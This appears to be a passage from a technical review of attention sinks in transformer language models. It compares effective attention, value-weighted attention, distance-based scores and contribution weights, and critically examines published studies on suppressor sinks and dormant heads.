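$$a_i^{\perp} = a_i - \mathrm{proj}_{\text{null}}(a_i), \qquad a_i^{\perp} Z = a_i Z .$$

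The example above shows the effect because it has three tokens but only two coordinates. Five times the sink's value vector plus the second token's is zero, so $(5, 1, 0)$ is a cancelling combination. Subtracting the projection of the attention weights onto it lowers the sink's weight by 0.712 and the second token's by 0.142. The resulting effective weights are −0.012, 0.058 and 0.100, which still produce (0.16, 0.10). They do not sum to 1, one is negative, and the third token now has the largest weight.

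In BERT, effective and raw attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and became less correlated as the texts grew towards 128. Brunner and colleagues found that effective attention lacked raw attention's large peak on SEP in the middle layers and its peak on punctuation in the last layers. In one head of layer 4, the attention on both CLS and SEP vanished, and the largest remaining off-diagonal weight linked the verb "make" to a "them" 48 positions away. They warn against extrapolating from this one example.

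Effective attention generally equals raw attention when a text has no more tokens than the head has coordinates, which is 128 in LLaMA2-7B. This is true even if the sink's value vector is a thousandth as long as the others, provided no combination of value vectors cancels exactly. Using effective attention would therefore usually change nothing on the 64-token texts that many sink studies use. Value-weighted attention has no such threshold, which Kobayashi and colleagues consider an advantage.

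Effective attention can also hide which tokens the head selected. It is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among all those that would give the same output, so it depends only on the output and the value vectors. Suppose two tokens have identical value vectors, and the head gives one a weight of 0.6 and the other almost nothing. If nothing else cancels, effective attention gives each about 0.3. These weights produce the same output, but they don't show that the first token supplied nearly all of the pair's contribution.

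Brunner and colleagues concluded more broadly that attention weights are not unique. They proved that if the number of tokens in a text exceeds the head dimension by at least two, other positive weights that sum to 1 generally produce the same output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the requirement that the head be able to compute these alternative weights from its queries and keys. This makes non-uniqueness harder to establish but doesn't change effective attention, which is defined without reference to queries or keys.

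### Do the two corrections agree?

In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) tested Brunner's observations on more data. They fine-tuned BERT-base on five language tasks and compared raw with effective attention, using an existing image classifier to sort the attention maps by visual pattern. On MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, the share of maps with only vertical stripes fell from 31.8% with raw attention to 13.0% with effective attention. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, it fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%.

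The MRPC result is hard to reconcile with the theory. According to Brunner and colleagues, texts in the MRPC development set have between 26 and 92 tokens, with an average of 58, so the correction should change nothing in many of them. One possible explanation is that the software padded every text to the maximum of 128 tokens. The filler tokens would then add rows to $Z$, and some combinations of rows would cancel that do not exist with the real tokens alone. The classifier had also been trained on raw maps, whose entries are never negative.

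Sun and Marasović then examined how much the final layer's CLS token attends to each type of token. With effective attention, SEP no longer dominated in any task except SST-2, and punctuation also received less attention. Attention to CLS hardly changed, whether from CLS itself or from other words. This contradicts Brunner's single example, and Sun and Marasović note that it also differs from Kobayashi's result, in which CLS also contributed little.

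The two studies used different versions of BERT and different measures. Kobayashi and colleagues averaged over the heads in each layer of pre-trained BERT without fine-tuning. Sun and Marasović fine-tuned BERT on tasks where the final answer is read from CLS, which encourages the model to put useful information there. Value-weighted attention falls in proportion to the length of the vector, whereas effective attention removes only what some combination of other tokens can cancel. Kobayashi's correlations suggest that CLS cancels less consistently than SEP. Both corrections agree on SEP, but only a comparison on the same heads and texts could show which is right about CLS.

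### The lengths depend on where zero is

Multiplying by length treats a zero vector as no contribution. Because attention weights sum to 1, however, one can subtract any fixed vector $c$ from every projected value and add it back once at the end:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j) = c + \sum_j a_{ij}\,\big(f(x_j) - c\big) .$$

The head's output stays the same for every text, and so does everything the model computes from it. But every length in the value-weighted map changes. In the three-token example, the shares become:

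| Vector subtracted from all values | Sink | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| The sink's value, (−0.2, 0) | 0% | 61% | 39% |
| The mean of the three values, (0.6, 0.33) | 77% | 13% | 10% |
| The second token's value, (1, 0) | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| A vector extremely far from all three | 70% | 20% | 10% |

Subtracting the sink's value, (−0.2, 0), from all three values gives (0, 0), (1.2, 0) and (1.2, 1). Their weighted sum is (0.36, 0.10), and adding back (−0.2, 0) gives (0.16, 0.10) as before. The last row reproduces the raw attention weights because all three vectors have nearly the same length when measured from a point far enough away.

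The identity matters in practice for models with value biases. The documentation page *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* describes how TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, uses it to simplify them. A head's value bias always adds the same vector $b_V W_O$ to the output, so the library moves it into the layer's output bias. The documentation does not discuss value-weighted attention. The effect on its lengths is a derivation from the identity, and the table above is a calculation, not a published measurement.

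Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the output bias because they consider a fixed vector irrelevant to the interaction between tokens. But they keep the value bias inside $f(x)$, although it too adds only a fixed vector. Suppose SEP's vector is short in some head because $x_j W_V$ nearly cancels $b_V$. Moving the bias out of $f(x)$ would make the vector's length approximately $\lVert b_V W_O \rVert$. If that is large, SEP would then appear to be a large contributor, even though the model's behavior had not changed. The published BERT figures all include the bias, so they do not show how often this would happen.

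The choice of zero is more arbitrary in some models than in others. Llama models have no value or output biases, so a head whose output is zero leaves the residual stream unchanged. The ordinary zero is therefore the right reference for measuring how much a head in these models adds. The sink's value is a better reference for measuring how far a head departs from its resting behaviour, because the sum then measures the difference from what the head would output if it attended only to the sink. But this makes the sink's contribution zero by construction, so this version cannot be used to test whether the sink matters.

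Differences between value vectors avoid the problem because they don't depend on the choice of zero. Moving 0.1 of the attention from the sink to the second token changes the output by $0.1 \times (1.2, 0)$, where $(1.2, 0)$ is the second token's value minus the sink's.

Effective attention also depends on the zero point. If we take the sink's value as zero, the effective weights in the example change from −0.012, 0.058 and 0.100 to 0, 0.2 and 0.1, so the second and third tokens swap ranks. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) proposes a variant called efficient attention, which happens to remove this dependence. It adds a column of ones to $Z$ before computing the projection, so that only combinations whose weights also sum to zero count as cancelling. Subtracting a fixed vector from all values does not change which combinations meet both conditions.

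But this variant keeps much of the sink. In the three-token example, no combination meets both conditions, so efficient attention returns the raw weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and single-coordinate values of 0, 1 and 2, efficient attention gives 0.758, 0.333 and −0.092. These new weights sum to 1 and produce the same output of 0.15, but the largest is still on the sink, whose value is zero. The negative weight contradicts Naim and Asher's claim that their weights always form a probability distribution. They tested efficient attention on small text classifiers with one attention layer, not on transformers, and found that it left the predictions nearly unchanged, as the algebra requires.

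### Which tools offer the measure

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, include an interactive viewer that shows value-weighted attention for small models without feed-forward blocks. They recommend this weighting because idle heads often attend to a token with a small value vector. They multiply by the length of the plain value vector $v_j$, before the output matrix is applied. This length depends on another arbitrary choice, the scale of each value coordinate. Doubling the first coordinate of every value vector and halving the matching row of $W_O$ leaves the head's output unchanged, but changes the plain lengths by different factors for different tokens. The projected value vectors, which Kobayashi and colleagues use, stay the same.

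For other models, users mostly have to compute the product themselves. Kobayashi and colleagues have published their code for BERT. Sun and Marasović have published code for effective attention, which is slower to compute because every head needs its own matrix decomposition. TransformerLens stores the attention weights and almost all other internal activations, as the tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* demonstrates for GPT-2, so the calculation takes only a few more lines of code. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* uses the CircuitsVis library to draw maps of the unmultiplied attention pattern.

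The default settings of TransformerLens also affect the result. Its weight processing moves the normalisation bias into the value biases, then moves the value biases into the output bias. In GPT-2, which has both kinds of bias, value-weighted attention can therefore differ between the original and processed weights, although both versions make the same predictions. Readers can reproduce a published value-weighted map of such a model only if they know which weights were used.

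## What do value norms leave out?

The length of a weighted value vector shows how large the vector is but not where it points. Value-weighted attention therefore scores a token that cancels part of a head's output just like one that adds to it. For two weighted value vectors $a$ and $b$, the length of the sum follows from

$$\lVert a+b\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,a\cdot b .$$

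Value norms leave out direction. If two tokens' attention-weighted value vectors each have length 1, their sum has length 2 when they point the same way, 1.41 when they are at right angles and 0 when they are opposite. Value-weighted attention gives each token 50% in all three cases. Two other measures account for direction, and both rank ordinary tokens better in removal tests. One of them has also led to the claim that sinks suppress the content of other tokens, but the evidence for that claim is weaker.

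### Distance from the output

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, compare each token's vector with the output it helps to form. They write the output $y_i$ of a whole attention block as a sum that contains one vector $t_{ij}$ for each token $j$. This vector combines the token's weighted projected values from all heads, and for $j = i$ it also includes the token's own residual stream. The score is

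$$\frac{\max\!\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ij}\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\!\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - t_{ik}\rVert_1\big)} ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all coordinates. A vector close to the output scores high, and one whose distance from the output exceeds the output's own length scores zero. Ferrando and colleagues chose this kind of length because the usual kind squares every coordinate, which lets a few outlier dimensions dominate.

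In the earlier three-token example, the weighted value vectors are (−0.14, 0) for the sink, (0.2, 0) for the second token and (0.1, 0.1) for the third, and the output is (0.16, 0.10). If we leave out the residual stream and normalisation, the distance-based scores are 37.5% for the second token, 62.5% for the third and 0% for the sink, which had 29% of the total by length.

To test the measure, Ferrando and colleagues multiplied the scores through the layers, as attention rollout does, and deleted the highest-ranked words from the input. The table shows the average drop in the probability of BERT's original prediction. A larger drop means that the deleted words mattered more to the prediction. The task in the first three datasets is to classify a review as positive or negative, and in the last it is to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural.

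| Dataset | Rollout of attention weights | Rollout of lengths | Rollout of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.300 |
| IMDB | 0.090 | 0.148 | 0.286 |
| Yelp | 0.076 | 0.082 | 0.212 |
| Verb agreement | 0.108 | 0.273 | 0.374 |

The last column uses ordinary squared distances, so it differs from the previous column only in how the score treats each token's vector. Switching to absolute values gave BERT little improvement (0.317 on SST-2) but raised RoBERTa's figure on IMDB from 0.203 to 0.266. These models have no causal mask and no first-token sink of the kind found in language models, so the results support using direction in general but provide little evidence about sinks.

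Cutting scores off at zero also loses information. Suppose two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (−2, 0), for an output of (1, 0). Their distances from the output are 2 and 3, both larger than the output's length of 1, so both tokens score zero even though the first supplies all of the output. The published measure includes the token's own residual stream in the sum, which should make such complete cancellation rarer. But a token that cancels much of what the others contribute can still get the same zero score as one that contributes nothing.

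### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, keep the sign. They measure how far each weighted value vector extends in the direction of the output. With $p_j$ for the projected value vector of token $j$, its contribution weight in a head is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot a_{ij}\,p_j}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} .$$

The weighted vectors add up to $o_i$, so the contribution weights in each row add up to $o_i\cdot o_i/\lVert o_i\rVert^2$, which is 1. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative or larger than 1. Writing the dot product as two lengths and a cosine separates three factors:

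$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\;\times\;\frac{\lVert p_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\;\times\;\cos(o_i, p_j) .$$

Attention maps show only the first factor. Value-weighted attention includes the first two, apart from the division by $\lVert o_i\rVert$, which is the same for every token in a row. In the three-token example, the factors are:

| Token | Attention weight | Relative length | Cosine with the output | Contribution weight |
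|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.7 | 1.06 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Second | 0.2 | 5.30 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Third | 0.1 | 7.50 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The sink's vector points against the output. Without it, the other two vectors would produce (0.30, 0.10), which is about two thirds longer than the actual output.

The sink's contribution can be negative in one row of the map and positive in another, even when the value vectors are the same. If the same head gives the sink 0.95 and the other two 0.03 and 0.02, the output becomes (−0.14, 0.02). This points roughly the same way as the sink's value vector, so the sink's contribution weight is 1.33 and the other two have small negative ones.

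Like value-weighted attention, contribution weights depend on which point is treated as zero. Taking the sink's value as zero changes the three contributions from −0.63, 0.90 and 0.73 to 0, 0.62 and 0.38. The formula also divides by the squared length of the output. If two weighted vectors of length 2 nearly cancel and leave an output of length 0.01, their contribution weights can be around 200 and −200, so a few such rows can dominate an average.

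In most of their experiments, Cunningham and Muça Cirone use a second version that projects each head's weighted vectors onto the output of the whole layer. The contributions then add up to 1 across all heads and tokens, so a head that adds almost nothing to the layer's output has a total close to zero. This makes it possible to compare heads, which raw attention weights and the single-head version don't allow.

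They argue that the older distance measure cannot distinguish vectors that reinforce the output from vectors that cancel it, and that it offers no principled way to turn distances into shares. The first objection is partly right, since opposing vectors mostly score zero. But their formula for the distance omits the attention weight, which Ferrando and colleagues include, and, contrary to the second objection, the published scores do add up to 1. Projection also brings back the sensitivity to outlier dimensions that the sum of absolute values was meant to avoid. If both the output and a token's vector are ten times larger in one coordinate than elsewhere, that coordinate counts a hundred times as much in the dot product. The experiments do not include the distance measure, so they do not show which measure is better.

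### Removing the tokens that each measure ranks highest

Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared four measures: attention weights, value-weighted attention, value-weighted attention divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. They used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on texts of up to 512 tokens, taken from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages). The test has three steps:

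1. For each head, average a token's score over its own position and all later ones.
2. Set the projected value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, starting from the bottom so that each change affects the layers above.
3. Measure how much the model's perplexity rises.

They then repeated the test by removing the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little damage if the measure is good. Contribution weights did best in both tests, for all four models and both datasets, and value-weighted attention did better than raw attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing low-ranked tokens by contribution weight also preserved accuracy at higher removal rates on question-answering and reasoning benchmarks such as MMLU, BoolQ and Winogrande. When they ranked all layers together, contribution weights still did best in most conditions, but by a smaller margin, and the results for Qwen3-8B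 and DeepSeek-7B became unstable.

The third and fourth measures differ only by the absolute value of the cosine, so the gain between them is good evidence that alignment with the output matters. The gain doesn't show whether the sign matters, because a token with a contribution of −0.6 ranks as high as one with 0.6. The small gain from dividing by the output's length is harder to interpret. Cunningham and Muça Cirone attribute it to each head's influence on the layer, but at any one position the divisor is the same for every head, so dividing by it can only change how much each position counts in the average.

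Cunningham and Muça Cirone also excluded sinks from these tests. They did not remove any token whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of BOS, because removing sinks does disproportionate damage to a model. The main results therefore concern the ranking of ordinary tokens and do not show that contribution weights score sinks correctly.

An additional test allowed the removal of sinks. Removing the tokens ranked highest by attention weight made the models collapse immediately, whereas removing those ranked highest by contribution weight raised perplexity more gradually. Cunningham and Muça Cirone count the collapse against attention weights, which in their view wrongly identify sinks as the most critical tokens. But in the main test, a measure scores higher when removing its top-ranked tokens does more damage, and by that criterion attention weights outperform contribution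 weights once sinks are included. Attention weights seem to be good for finding tokens that the model needs in order to function, and contribution weights for finding ordinary tokens whose content supports the prediction.

The collapse could come from a change to the first token itself rather than from what other tokens lose. Zeroing a value leaves that layer's attention weights unchanged, whereas Xiao and colleagues changed them by dropping the first tokens from memory. But the first token attends only to itself, so zeroing its value also removes its own attention update. In the lowest layers, this may prevent massive activations from forming, which would disturb every sink in the layers above.

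A model can depend on a sink that scores low. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the measures ranked some of them low. Removing low-ranked tokens therefore damaged this model early, while the models with a single sink remained stable.

### How much each factor explains

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested which factors determine contributions in Llama-3.1-8B by fitting a line through the origin to five million sampled contribution weights, using either one factor or the product of two as the predictor. The table gives the share of variance explained ($R^2$) on FineWeb-Edu. The results on GSM8K were similar.

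| Factors in the product | First token | Other tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 | 0.055 |
| Relative length | 0.027 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.518 | 0.028 | 0.036 |
| Attention weight × length | 0.157 | 0.579 | 0.489 |
| Attention weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 | 0.305 |
| Length × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 | 0.020 |

Value-weighted attention explains only 16% of the variance for the first token. For other tokens it explains 58%, and replacing the value norm with the cosine raises this to 83%, which is the clearest measure of what the norm leaves out.

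When all tokens are pooled, however, the product with length explains more than the product with the cosine. This is likely because length separates the first token, which has a short value vector, from the rest, while the cosine accounts for differences within each group.

The regression doesn't support Cunningham and Muça Cirone's strong conclusion that the first token's contribution is independent of its attention scores. By definition, the contribution is proportional to the attention weight if the other two factors stay the same. A factor that hardly varies explains little variance, even if the contribution depends heavily on it. If every head gave the sink an attention weight between 0.90 and 0.95, differences in attention would explain almost none of the differences in contribution, but a head that gave it 0.1 would still receive much less of its vector.

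The averages for the first token in three LLaMA models give a simpler picture of the gap between attention and contribution:

| Measure | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Value-weighted attention | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Contribution weight | 0.243 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the 8B model, the first token gets 71% of the attention but supplies 14% of the layer's output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone write that contribution weights lower the first token's share further than value-weighting does. That is true of the two larger models, but in the 1B model the contribution weight is higher than the value-weighted share (0.243 against 0.147). The figures for the 3B and 8B models are identical on all three measures, which is implausible for two different networks and looks like a copying error. So there are at most two independent results,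 one supporting the claim and one contradicting it.

The three measures are also hard to compare. Cunningham and Muça Cirone do not mention rescaling value-weighted attention so that each row sums to 1, and without that step 0.159 is a length rather than a share. The contribution figures are averages of signed numbers, so strong positive and negative contributions could cancel out. The average is positive, so the first token on balance reinforces the layer's output, which is relevant to the claim that it acts as a suppressor.

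*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports that in models with full attention, visual sinks take 29% to 77% of the attention within the image, but the norm of their contribution is only 3% to 16% of the output's norm. Removing that contribution barely changes the output's direction, and the cosine similarity with the original stays at 0.98 or above. Gemma-4 is an exception. Its sliding-window layers cannot attend to the sink in the text, its visual sinks have value vectors of ordinary size, and removing their contribution lowers the cosine similarity to between 0.02 and 0.67.

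The first token also distorts the entropy of a head's attention. In the 8B model, the average entropy is 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it, equivalent to an even spread over about 3 and 14 tokens if the logarithms are natural. With the first token still excluded, value-weighted attention has an entropy of 2.58, and the absolute values of the contribution weights give 2.27, or about 10 tokens. The lengths of the value vectors therefore hardly change how concentrated the weights on the other tokens look, but direction makes them look more concentrated. However, multiplying evenly spread weights by any factor that varies between tokens lowers their entropy, so the drop alone does not show that direction picks out the right tokens.

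### Do sinks suppress other tokens?

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's projected value vector has an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 with other tokens' vectors, which have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with one another. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, using value vectors before the output matrix is applied. The median cosine similarity between the sink and other tokens was −0.1 to −0.2. Between ordinary tokens, it was about 0.1 in Llama and Mistral and 0.4 in Gemma. The sink's vector was also short, with a median length between 0.05 and 0.30 times the typical length.

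Mudarisov and colleagues also checked whether the sink's value vector clusters with those of the other highly attended tokens. For the 16 tokens with the most attention, they scored how closely the weighted value vectors cluster around their sum, compared with those of the remaining tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, the score was about 0.6 without the sink and 0.15 with it. They interpret the sink as a learned subtraction along a direction that the other values share, rather than a pure no-op.

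Cunningham and Muça Cirone go further and call sinks active suppressors of information. Their argument starts from the output's length. Let $\alpha$ be the sink share, $s$ the sink's projected value vector and $w$ the average of the other projected values, weighted by the attention they receive. Then $o = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)w$, and

$$\lVert o\rVert^2 = \alpha^2\lVert s\rVert^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,s\cdot w + (1-\alpha)^2\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

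If $s \cdot w$ is negative, the middle term shortens the output. Setting the derivative to zero gives the sink share at which the output is shortest:

$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2 - s\cdot w}{\lVert w - s\rVert^2} .$$

In the three-token example, $w$ is (1, 0.33) and $\alpha^{*}$ is 0.85. At $\alpha^{*}$ the output has a length of 0.05, compared with 0.20 if the sink takes all the attention. A head's output can therefore be closer to zero when some attention stays on other tokens. In practice $w$ changes from token to token, but Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that treating $\lVert w\rVert$ and $s\cdot w$ as constants within a head fits Llama-3.1-8B well, with a median $R^2$ above 0.7 in most layers.

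A minimum below 1 is weaker evidence of suppression than it seems, because it occurs whenever the cosine between $s$ and $w$ is smaller than $\lVert s\rVert/\lVert w\rVert$. Even a sink at right angles to everything else would have one. How much the opposition matters depends on the vectors' lengths, which can be estimated from the published averages. Suppose ordinary value vectors have length 1 and cosines of 0.2 with one another, and the sink's vector has length 0.1 and a cosine of −0.2 with each. If the head spreads its remaining attention evenly over many tokens, the average of their value vectors has a length of about 0.447.

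| Sink share | Output length | Output length if the sink's value were zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| 0.5 | 0.206 | 0.224 |
| 0.7 | 0.120 | 0.134 |
| 0.8 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 0.88 (minimum) | 0.080 | 0.054 |
| 0.95 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 |

In this calculation, most of the reduction comes from moving attention to the sink's short value vector. When the sink receives 0.7 of the attention, the direction of its vector shortens the output by another tenth. Above 0.8, the output is longer than it would be if the sink's value were zero, because the sink's vector adds more length than it cancels. With a sink vector of length 0.3, this crossover falls to 0.57. Real heads vary around these averages, but "suppressor" can at most describe a sink that receives a moderate share of attention. A head that gives its sink 0.95 of its attention mainly outputs the sink's vector.

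The main causal evidence comes from an experiment that shrank the value vector of the sink, the first token. Cunningham and Muça Cirone multiplied it by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, and measured perplexity on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the factor fell. Shrinking the vector should have changed little if it had no function, so the result is good evidence against the view that sink values are negligible throughout this model.

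The experiment does not show that the sink's function is to oppose other tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone split the sink's vector into a part along the average direction of ordinary values and a part at right angles to it, but the experiment shrinks both together. If later layers just rely on receiving a constant vector, as in the implicit-bias account of Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, shrinking the whole vector would also raise perplexity. Shrinking only the opposing part would distinguish the two explanations. The experiment also changes many heads at once, and sinks can differ from head to head. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that zeroing the sink's value changed the final representations very little for some sinks and substantially for others.

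The proposed purpose of the opposition is to cancel "semantic drift". Softmax gives every token at least a little attention, and because ordinary values share a direction, many small weights can add up to an unwanted push in that direction. To support this, Cunningham and Muça Cirone plot a head's outputs against the cone that contains 90% of ordinary value vectors. The shortest outputs lie outside the cone when the sink is in place and inside it when the sink's value is set to zero. But without the sink, every output is a sum of ordinary values with positive weights, so it will usually point in a similar direction to them. The plot shows that the sink changes the direction of short outputs, but not whether the push it cancels would harm the model's predictions.

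### From a layer's output to the model's answer

A contribution weight measures how much of one layer's output a token supplies, but the prediction may depend on only a small part of that output. Suppose that in the three-token example, later layers use only the second coordinate. The output's second coordinate is 0.10, all from the third token. The second token has the highest contribution weight, at 0.90, and the sink has −0.63, but neither affects the prediction through this head. A token can also add a long vector that a later layer subtracts, as happens with massive activations.

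The removal tests partly address this, because they measure perplexity at the end of the network. They show that tokens with high contribution weights matter more on average when the same kind of intervention affects many tokens and layers, but they do not show that the largest contribution in a particular head identifies the word behind a particular answer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) raises the related objection that attention weights and the measures derived from them cover only one part of a layer, while its other components can also change how much information from each token reaches the output. Contribution weights computed from attention output alone leave out the residual stream and the feed-forward block, so a token that supplies most of a head's output may still account for little of the vector that the next layer receives.

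## Is a head that attends to a sink doing nothing?

Some heads that attend to a sink add almost nothing to the residual stream, while others add a substantial vector. The difference lies in the sink's projected value vector, so the heads' attention maps can look the same. If this vector is close to zero, the token is a no-op sink, and a head that attends to it is effectively off. If the vector has an ordinary length, the token is a broadcast sink, and the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it. Researchers have found both kinds, sometimes in the same model.

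### Heads that turn on and off

On the no-op view, a head attends to the sink only at tokens where its function does not apply, and the sink share shows how far the head is off. Suppose the sink's projected value is exactly zero. If $a_{is}$ is the sink share at token $i$, and $w_i$ is the average of the other projected values, weighted by the attention they receive, then

$$o_i = (1 - a_{is})\, w_i .$$

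When the sink takes 99% of the attention, 1% of $w_i$ remains, compared with 80% when the sink takes 20%. Deleting the sink's column and rescaling the row removes this factor.

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) demonstrated such switching in a transformer with one head and one feed-forward block. They trained it on artificial text that starts with BOS. Most characters in the text depend only on the one before, with fixed probabilities estimated from Shakespeare, but the character after a trigger (t, e or a space) repeats the one before the trigger. The trained head attends to the preceding character at triggers and to BOS elsewhere, and BOS has the shortest value vector. Removing the head's output did not worsen predictions after ordinary characters, but it made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing.

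They also worked out why training shrinks the value of BOS. After an ordinary character $v$, the feed-forward block already supplies the correct log-probabilities, $\log p_v$. In a simplified version of the model, where BOS has a score of $\alpha$ and the $M$ other tokens have a score of zero, the output is

$$\log p_v + \frac{e^{\alpha}\beta + \sum_k M_k\, \xi_k\, e_k}{e^{\alpha} + M} .$$

Here $\beta$ is the value vector of BOS, $M_k$ is the number of times character $k$ occurs, and $\xi_k e_k$ is that character's value vector. Since the first term is already right, the fraction can only add error. Raising $\alpha$ reduces the weight on the ordinary characters' values but increases the weight on $\beta$, so training also shrinks $\beta$. The smaller $\beta$ is, the less error comes from attending to BOS, and more attention to BOS in turn makes training shrink $\beta$ further. Guo and colleagues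 call this mutual reinforcement. They found a similar pattern in checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, on one short prompt. In layer 24, attention to the sinks rose early in training and then stayed above 0.9, while the sinks' value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

The equation also shows that the value of BOS does not have to be zero. The predictions are perfect whenever all coordinates of the fraction are equal, because adding a constant to all scores does not change the output of the final softmax. If $\alpha$ is small, $\beta$ can make them equal by cancelling the other tokens' values, much like the suppressors discussed earlier. Such a model would have no strong sink, but training ended with a large $\alpha$.

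Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2-7B (layer 16, head 25, counting from zero) whose behaviour depends on the type of text. On Wikipedia articles it attends mainly to the first token, and setting its output to zero hardly changes the model's loss. On code from GitHub it spreads its attention over other tokens, and zeroing its output increases the loss significantly. This is good evidence that a strong sink can mark an inactive head, but it comes from one head that they chose for its clear behaviour.

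### Removing heads that look dormant

If attention to the first token were a reliable sign that a head is off, removing the heads with the strongest sinks would do little harm to the model's performance. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and found that removing a head with a strong BOS sink had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. However, a model with hundreds of heads may tolerate the loss of any one because others can make up for it.

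In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed many heads at once from 14 Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 models. For each MMLU prompt, they scored every head, set the outputs of those beyond a threshold to zero and recorded the model's accuracy. One score was the average attention on the first token. Others measured entropy, the lengths of the value vectors, or the length of the head's output, directly or relative to the other heads in the layer. The table shows the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original.

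| Model | Heads chosen by first-token attention | Heads chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The average length of a head's output, relative to its layer, was the best score in 8 of the 14 models. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues conclude that small outputs indicate inactivity more reliably than attention weights do. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because the last column takes the best of 11 scores for each model.

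The OLMo-2 results are also weak evidence about whether sinks are no-ops. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had to lower the threshold for first-token attention to 0.077 in order to label 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as dormant on MMLU. The other 85% of heads therefore gave the first token less than 8% of their attention, which is too little to call a sink. Without the four OLMo-2 models, the averages are 5.9% and 10.3%, so the gap is smaller but still clear.

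The Llama figures are harder for the no-op view to explain. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 46% of heads in the 8B model of the LLaMA 3.1 family give BOS at least 0.8 of their attention on average. Yet Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove only 8.56% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B when they started with the strongest first-token sinks. Two explanations are possible:

- A head with an average sink share of 0.9 may be fully active at a tenth of the tokens, and removing the head for the whole prompt also removes its output there. This fits the no-op view.
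- The sink's value may not be negligible, so that removing the head takes away a vector that later layers rely on. This contradicts the no-op view.

Setting only the sink's value to zero would separate these explanations, but setting the head's whole output to zero would not, because that also removes the values of other tokens that the head passes on.

### Sinks that mark groups of tokens

A sink can also pass on information, even if its value vector never changes. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) describes a mechanism called "catch, tag, release". A sink in the middle of a text catches the attention of the tokens after it, and the head adds the sink's value to each of them as a tag. The tag stays in the residual stream, where a later layer can use it to tell tagged tokens from the rest.

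They illustrate this with a task in which a model has to average the numbers after a separator whose position varies. Each number $x_i$ starts as the vector $(x_i, -1)$ and the separator as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is large. Take the sequence 4, 2, separator, 1, 3 with $s = 30$:

1. In the first layer, the score between two vectors is their dot product. The last token's score for the separator is 30, while its highest score for a number is $3 \times 4 + 1 = 13$, so nearly all its attention goes to the separator. The same is true of the 1.
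2. The value matrix keeps only the second coordinate and reverses its sign. The separator's value is therefore (0, 30), and adding it turns the last two tokens into approximately (1, 29) and (3, 29).
3. The numbers before the separator cannot see it. They attend to one another, receive (0, 1), and become (4, 0) and (2, 0). The separator attends to itself and becomes (0, 0).
4. In the second layer, the scores depend on the second coordinate. The last token divides its attention equally between the two tagged tokens and reads their first coordinates, which gives an average of 2.

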